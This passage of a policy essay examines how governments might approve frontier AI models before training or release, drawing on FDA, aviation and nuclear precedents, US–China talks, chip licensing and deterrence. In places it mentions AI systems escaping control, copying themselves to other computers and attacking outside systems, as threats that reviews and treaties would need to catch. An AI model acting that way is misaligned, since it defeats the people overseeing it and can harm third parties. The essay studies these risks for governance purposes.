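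Some people think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money, which is plausible given how little its tests counted in June. Critics fear that political staff will alter or bury its findings. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this had happened, because the administration in June stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Sen. Budd asked two White House officials by letter to let it publish where possible (Sen. Budd's office, 2026). The centre's NIST page does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the ban may not cover foreign models.

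### When the deadline passes

OpenAI's proposal would make a CAISI review compulsory before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI did not finish the review in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the rule would therefore constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. A developer could cause the delay by submitting several models at once. The institute suggests a time-limited extension instead.

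If developers cannot proceed until the agency answers, a delay has the same effect as a ban, but nobody has to justify it. Officials who feared being blamed for a disaster would face the least personal risk if they made no decision.

Spare capacity matters more than it might seem. In September 2026 opponents in the Senate blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models. Suppose such a board received λ applications a year at random and could finish μ reviews a year if it were always busy. If it handled one application at a time and reviews varied randomly in length, a standard queueing model gives

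average wait = 1 / (μ − λ)

and the share of applications that miss a deadline D is e^(−(μ−λ)D). With 26 applications a year and a 45-day deadline, the results are as follows.

| Reviews the board could finish in a year | Average time to a decision | Share that miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 91 days | 61% |
| 40 | 26 days | 18% |
| 60 | 11 days | 2% |

A board able to finish 30 reviews in the time it receives 26 applications would still miss most of its deadlines. Automatic approval at the deadline would release more than half of the models without a finished review, while automatic refusal would keep the average model waiting three months. A real board would run several reviews at once and might drop cases that had already passed the deadline, so the exact figures matter less than how quickly the wait grows as spare capacity runs out.

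The FDA uses both defaults. A company that wants to test a new drug on people can start 30 days after it applies unless the FDA objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. The difference makes sense because a trial involves relatively few people, who are closely monitored, and the FDA can stop it.

AI law could make the same distinction. After 45 days without an answer, a developer could offer a hosted model to a limited number of named customers, with full logs. The agency could take one 30-day extension before wider access began. The developer could not release open weights until the agency approved them, even if its decision was late, but could ask a judge to order the agency to decide. The agency should also have to say within five days whether an application is complete. Otherwise, it could avoid every deadline by asking for more documents.

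### Medicines, reactors and aircraft

Regulators of other dangerous products have never worked at anything like the pace of AI.

| Review | Time allowed or taken | Changes of leading AI model in that time, at one every seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Board bill | 45 days | About 1 |
| S. 5616, first review | 90 days | About 2 |
| New medicine, FDA priority target | 8 months | 5 |
| New medicine, FDA standard target | 12 months | 7 |
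| Two reactors at Vogtle, Georgia | Almost 4 years | 29 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | About 5 years | 38 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the older agencies, because the figure for the aircraft includes years of design and flight testing, while an AI developer would apply with a finished model. But it still shows that an AI approval body can't copy their procedures unchanged.

Drug review offers the best evidence that money can speed up approval. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has aimed to decide about 90% of applications by set deadlines. Review times fell a great deal. However, in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding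 is right, reviewers who are short of time approve doubtful products to meet the target, so an AI agency should track what happens to models it clears in the final week before a deadline.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of delegating approval work to the company being regulated. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of Boeing's own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. According to an early safety analysis, MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA engineers didn't learn of the change. The software also relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people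 in total.

Delegation made a late change easier to miss, though it didn't cause the crashes by itself. AI developers often make late changes, such as relaxing a filter or letting a model use new tools. Approval should therefore cover a particular set of weights, safeguards and tools, and the developer should have to report any change that gives the model more power. A government tester, rather than an employee of the developer, should decide whether the change needs a new review.

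### Testing "Certified Safe"

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) is the most developed plan for applying such methods to AI. It draws mainly on type certification, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. Only the largest AI projects would need approval, once before a large training run and again before deployment. A developer would have to show through experiments that its model was safe, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

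The plan's best feature is that approval starts before training, because officials could then set conditions for securing the cluster and isolating agents during tests. But the second approval would have to come before a developer's own staff used the model, not just before release.

The comparison with aircraft is weakest on evidence. Engineers can calculate the greatest load a wing should meet in service and test whether it survives one and a half times that load, but there is no accepted way to measure how close a model is to escaping control. According to AP, there is no standard way to test AI agents even on simple jobs such as booking a flight. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, says that checking only the final booking can miss a serious mistake along the way. A certificate issued today would mean that a model had passed the available tests, which is useful to know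 but doesn't establish that the model is safe.

Aircraft designs also change slowly, but the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a design it first certified in 1967, and reviewers concentrated on what had changed. AI developers release small updates constantly. If officials compare each version only with the one before, ten minor changes could add up to a very different model that nobody has examined as a whole. A certificate should lapse after about six months, and the next review should cover the complete system.

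The agency would also need to update its tests faster than American agencies usually write rules. Mark and Scher support approval in principle but warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, for example, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Congress could define the harms itself and let the agency revise the tests after a short public comment period.

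*Certified Safe* is therefore a good outline of when to involve officials. It is much less convincing on whether they would decide correctly, and its proposal would need shorter deadlines than any of the regimes it resembles.

### A decision within hours

Some requests can't wait even 45 days. The FDA already handles comparable requests by telephone. If a patient is dying and no approved treatment is suitable, a doctor can call at any hour and ask to use an experimental drug. An official can agree during the call, for that patient only, and the doctor then sends the full paperwork within 15 working days.

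An AI agency could adapt that procedure for defenders who need a model it hasn't cleared.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| When training ends | The developer files a short dossier on the model's abilities, test results and controls |
| Hour 0 | The developer and the organisation under attack call the duty officer |
| Hour 1 | A panel meets: a tester, a security specialist and an official with power to decide |
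| Hours 1 to 5 | The tester runs a fixed set of escape and misuse tests, while the specialist checks the isolation and asks whether a cleared model would do |
| Hour 6 | The panel decides by majority and gives written reasons |
| Hour 78 | Permission ends, 72 hours after it began, unless the panel renews it |
| Day 14 | A different team completes a full review of the model and the decision |

Four hours of tests won't reveal every dangerous ability. The panel would base its decision mostly on limits it can check, such as who may use the model, which systems the model can reach and how quickly someone can switch it off. The panel could never permit open weights or general sale. If it didn't answer by hour six, the request would fail, though a developer facing a real attack could still use the defensive exception.

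Staffing such a panel is affordable if only one of its three seats has someone on duty around the clock. Covering a seat at all hours takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays. Doing this for all three seats would cost about $5.3 million a year on IFP's salary estimate, more than half of CAISI's appropriation. Doing it for one duty officer's seat would cost about $1.8 million, and ordinary reviewers could take turns being on call for the other two.

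### A trial before the power begins

No agency has shown that it can do all this. Congress could test whether one can by running a one-year trial before approval becomes compulsory. Reviewers would examine every new frontier model within 45 days and record whether they would have approved it, while developers released their models as usual. The Government Accountability Office would keep the verdicts sealed and later compare them with what happened after release.

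Real releases alone would be too few to measure how accurately reviewers decide. If one model in fifty is dangerous, a year with 26 models has a 59% chance of including no dangerous ones (0.98^26). The auditors should also give reviewers a mix of sound models and models in which outside researchers have planted faults, such as a tendency to copy themselves to other computers. If reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. With 80 planted faults and the same detection rate, the margin would shrink to about ten percentage points either way.

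Past incidents would provide a second test. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Reviewers could review the test records from before some of those incidents, along with records for models that caused no trouble. They shouldn't know which models caused incidents, because almost any disaster looks predictable to people who know it happened.

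The auditors should give some models to two teams separately. If the teams disagreed on a third of these models, a developer's chance of approval would depend heavily on which team reviewed its application. Unannounced drills at night and at weekends would test whether the duty panel could decide within six hours.

A reasonable standard would require the agency to decide on 90% of models within 45 days, catch at least 70% of planted faults, and refuse no more than 5% of sound models. These numbers are a matter of judgement, and Congress might accept more mistaken refusals for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If the agency met the deadline but missed most of the faults, Congress should improve the tests before making approval compulsory. If the agency caught the faults but took four months, it would need more reviewers.

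## Whether approval rules can bind rival states

Even a quick and accurate American approval body would have no authority over a laboratory in Beijing. Opponents of prior approval therefore argue that a country that waits for permission will lose to one that doesn't. Donald Trump said in November, "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his abbreviation for superintelligence), according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

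How far a review sets a country back in a race depends on whether it delays release or internal use. A developer loses some revenue and user feedback when a review delays release, but a review before internal use also slows work on the next model. Suppose a country leads by six months and its staff must wait 45 days before using each new model. If its rival doesn't wait, the delays could erase the lead after four models.

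A rival can also catch up by stealing the model's weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that no AI company then had security likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign state. A licence that required better security might preserve more of a country's lead than would be lost waiting for approval.

In his remark, Trump also assumes that the winner controls what it has built. But Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, the winner might lose control of its system instead of gaining an advantage.

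### What China already requires

China requires companies to get approval before releasing some AI models. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that a provider must register any model that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and must pass a security assessment before deployment. The provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. A 2025 national standard sets out more detailed tests for 31 categories of risk.

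These rules mainly concern content and ordinary security. A separate government framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it isn't binding. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks, which suggests that a Chinese developer can still pass its assessment without such tests. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so the measures don't cover training or purely internal use.

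The race objection is therefore fairly weak against approval before public release, because Chinese companies face a review at that point too. It is much stronger against approval before training or internal deployment, because an American developer might have to wait while a Chinese one would not.

### An exception for the other side's conduct

Lawmakers could answer the objection with a clause that suspends the approval rule whenever a rival country trains a dangerous model without restraint. But if both countries adopt such a clause, whether each country's rule stays in force depends on what its officials believe about the other's secret projects.

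Suppose each government has a 10% chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has gone ahead without approval. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one government makes this mistake within five years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Once that government suspends its own rule, the other has a real reason to do the same, so both rules can disappear without either country cheating.

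Governments have overestimated their rivals before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead, but by then the supposed gap had helped justify a large build-up. An approval exception based on a rival's conduct is safe only if there is a reliable way to check what the rival is doing.

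### Self-defence in international law

The international rules on force also combine a ban with a defensive exception. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must immediately report its actions to the Security Council. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace.

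If the UN Security Council does nothing, the state can keep fighting. Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, so a state that has a veto, or an ally with one, may never have to stop. Under the draft clause for an AI law, by contrast, emergency use ends unless the approval body or a judge extends it.

The duty to report has had some effect. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice counted the United States' failure to report against its claim of self-defence. A developer or government that claims to have acted in an emergency but did not report the action should face the same suspicion.

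Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 allows a state to act before an attack begins. Those who think it does usually rely on Daniel Webster's test from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Webster later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force used also had to be reasonable and limited by that need.

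Governments have since stretched this test a long way. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor because it believed Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. In 2002 the White House argued in its security strategy for adapting the concept of an imminent threat to enemies that might use weapons of mass destruction. The Justice Department went further in a 2011 paper on killing American members of al-Qaeda, saying that an imminent threat did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. The argument had moved from what an enemy was about to do to what it might one day be able to do, and people who fear a rival's AI now argue the same way.

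Webster's test would be useful in an AI treaty because it rules out most excuses for racing. Training a model in response to a rival leaves plenty of time for deliberation, so it would fail the test, but running a finished model against a spreading attack could meet it. The duties to report at once and to do no more than necessary would also suit such a treaty.

A training run is not an armed attack, so it would not ordinarily give another country the right to use force in self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. International law also contains no general ban on training dangerous models, so states would have to agree on one before they could debate exceptions to it.

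### An agency and a treaty for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Governments would first require risk assessments of frontier training runs and might later require approval for each run, as they do for some dangerous biological experiments and rocket launches. The agency would help countries adopt similar rules and would check that they complied.

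A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join by linking access to technology with inspection, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does. A country without certified rules could not import advanced AI chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would check at random that it was where its owner claimed. The plan relies on the industry being very concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas the goods controlled by nuclear suppliers have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

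Access to chips is a strong incentive for a country that can't make them, but it is a weaker one for China and weakens further as China's own chips improve. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, but he also says it is ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it is allowed to buy under licence while it builds its own supply. Trump said in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) that if America won't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his plan and expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

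The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a much stricter agreement much sooner. In November 2025 its researcher Aaron Scher and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a draft text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. It would also restrict research that could make powerful AI possible with less computing.

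These limits would stop frontier development. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the proposed maximum. MIRI chose low limits because it thinks nobody knows how close superintelligence is, and because training methods keep improving. But a low limit is easier to break in secret. The table's figures are for H100 chips running at 40% of their peak.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
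|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | About 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^26 operations could concentrate on very large data centres, which are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. To enforce MIRI's limit, they would have to find a thousand chips, which might fit in an ordinary-looking building. The draft's 16-chip rule makes sense for this reason, but it would subject many universities and companies to inspection.

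Iraq joined the NPT and let the IAEA inspect its declared sites, yet it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work.

A state can also leave a treaty openly. Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

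Three months is enough time for a withdrawing state to complete a large training run. With a million H100s already installed, it could complete a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in about nine days. An AI treaty should therefore require a departing state to shut down or hand over its largest clusters before its withdrawal takes effect. Governments would be reluctant to agree to this because they want a way out if the other side cheats. They might accept it more readily if the chips themselves enforced the limit.

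### Chips that need a licence

A chip could require a current digital permit before taking part in a large training run. An approval body would issue the permit and sign it with a secret key. The chip would check the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm a permit but can't create one. If the permit was missing, forged or out of date, the run would stop.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that could let rival states check each other's compliance with a limit on AI computation. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could monitor all data going in and out. These processors would identify themselves to each other and add up the work done across a cluster. They could then prove that a model had used less than the agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact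 figure or anything else about the model. This would help because neither state wants the other's inspectors to learn how its best models work.

If opened, the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The second processor might need an update about every three months and would block the chip without one. States could also require several governments to approve a large run.

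Under joint approval, either state could stop a training run before it began by refusing to sign. A Security Council veto can have the opposite effect, because it can protect a state that is already fighting. The power to stop a run is reassuring if the run is dangerous, but China could also block an American model meant to repair hospital software, and the United States could block a similar Chinese model. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring joint consent only for new training and letting states run finished models for defence without it.

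The technology is still far from ready for this job. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they warned that early versions might have weaker security and support only simple rules. Nvidia's confidential computing protections did not yet work across several chips, and a frontier training run may use 100,000. The enclosure would also have to resist a government that owned the chips and could spend years trying to open them.

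Getting rival states to trust such a chip is as difficult as engineering it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which the company denied having. Chinese officials would be unlikely to welcome an American chip built with an off switch. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design so that both sides can examine it, and letting both sides monitor the factories in case someone alters the chip during manufacture.

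Chips made before the change would remain a gap. Nearly all of them would still work three years later, and there are already enough for many large training runs. Even if the world's stock of AI computing doubled every year, reducing their share to an eighth by then, inspectors would need to locate them or governments would need to buy them back.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect a great power to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could gain overwhelming power or lose control of a system that could threaten everyone. Because every state knows this, they argue, none should risk an all-out attempt to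 gain such power.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the major powers. A state would begin with spying and could move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, it could attack power plants or bomb data centres. The three want governments to make these steps clear to each other and to build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

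The plan has an advantage over a treaty because it doesn't depend on anyone's promise. It is also less extreme than the pivotal act Yudkowsky described, because it would stop particular projects without giving one actor lasting control of all the others.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everybody would notice, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on its guess about a research project. A government might well hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed country on that basis, and its rival would know that.

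Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is for states to judge a rival's progress in AI. Spies can count chips and measure electricity use, but a better algorithm might produce a sudden advance without changing either. They could also mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one. Supporters of deterrence can reply that a frontier project employs many people and uses enormous buildings, so a capable intelligence service would probably learn a good deal about it. That may be enough to show that the project exists, but a state deciding when to attack also needs to know how far the project has progressed.

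The record of sabotage is also discouraging. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, Iraq began a secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI developer could recover even faster if it kept copies of its model weights elsewhere.

Sabotage might still delay a project that its owner couldn't hide or quickly rebuild. But the threat of sabotage would give states good reason to hide their data centres and keep inspectors out, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

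### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun talks on AI. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to them at a summit in May 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump's administration. The two sides met in September during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carries the state news agency's account, calls the exchanges candid and constructive.

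Later that month the presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House expected another meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But on 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the technical talks were "still a work in progress" and that he had nothing to announce (Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)).

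Bessent was more hopeful. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful, but it wouldn't oblige either country to run the tests or to hold back a model that fails.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, in its account, supports keeping AI under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether an officer could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's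 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The next day Trump announced, without giving details, that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, though he had long argued that regulation would help China. Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

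By early December, the dialogue had produced an agreed channel for warnings and a spoken understanding about military AI, but no public limit on training or release. If AI agents escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call over that channel might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. The call would be more convincing if the two governments had already agreed on what technical evidence to send with it.

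Other countries may try to broaden the talks. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to reach an AI safety pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. He would need American and Chinese consent.

### How to find out whether restraint can be verified

Some Chinese and Western experts agree that verification is the weak point. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and Cambridge University, assessed 24 countries and found that most were weaker in testing and verification than in setting up institutions. It calls for coordinated checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments, but it does not cover military AI, which states would have the most reason to hide.

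Before either accepted a binding limit, the United States and China could run trials, starting with an attempt to account for every advanced chip. If the world had 10 million of them and auditors couldn't find 1%, those 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. To keep the same 29-day margin under MIRI's lower limit, auditors could miss no more than 1,000 chips, or 0.01%. A trial count in a few data centres on each side would show which of these error rates was realistic.

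Each government should also give sealed chips to its best engineers and give them a year to try to break in. If either team could forge a licence or extract a key without leaving a trace, the chips would not be ready to enforce a treaty. Both teams would have a reason to hide what they found, since a secret weakness would let their own country cheat. Independent laboratories should therefore attack the same chips and publish their results.

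In a trial, inspectors could then look for forbidden training runs that the host country had hidden among ordinary work. If there were 20 hidden runs and the inspectors found them all, their true detection rate could still be as low as about 86%. Whether that was good enough would depend on how quickly they found each run, because finding one after the model was finished would be of little use.

Better algorithms could make the result of a successful trial out of date. If the computation needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a secret project that needed 1,000 chips today would need only 125 in three years. Inspectors would have to repeat the trial with smaller and smaller clusters. If they began to miss some, the two countries would have to inspect laboratories and researchers as well as chips, which both would find much harder to accept.
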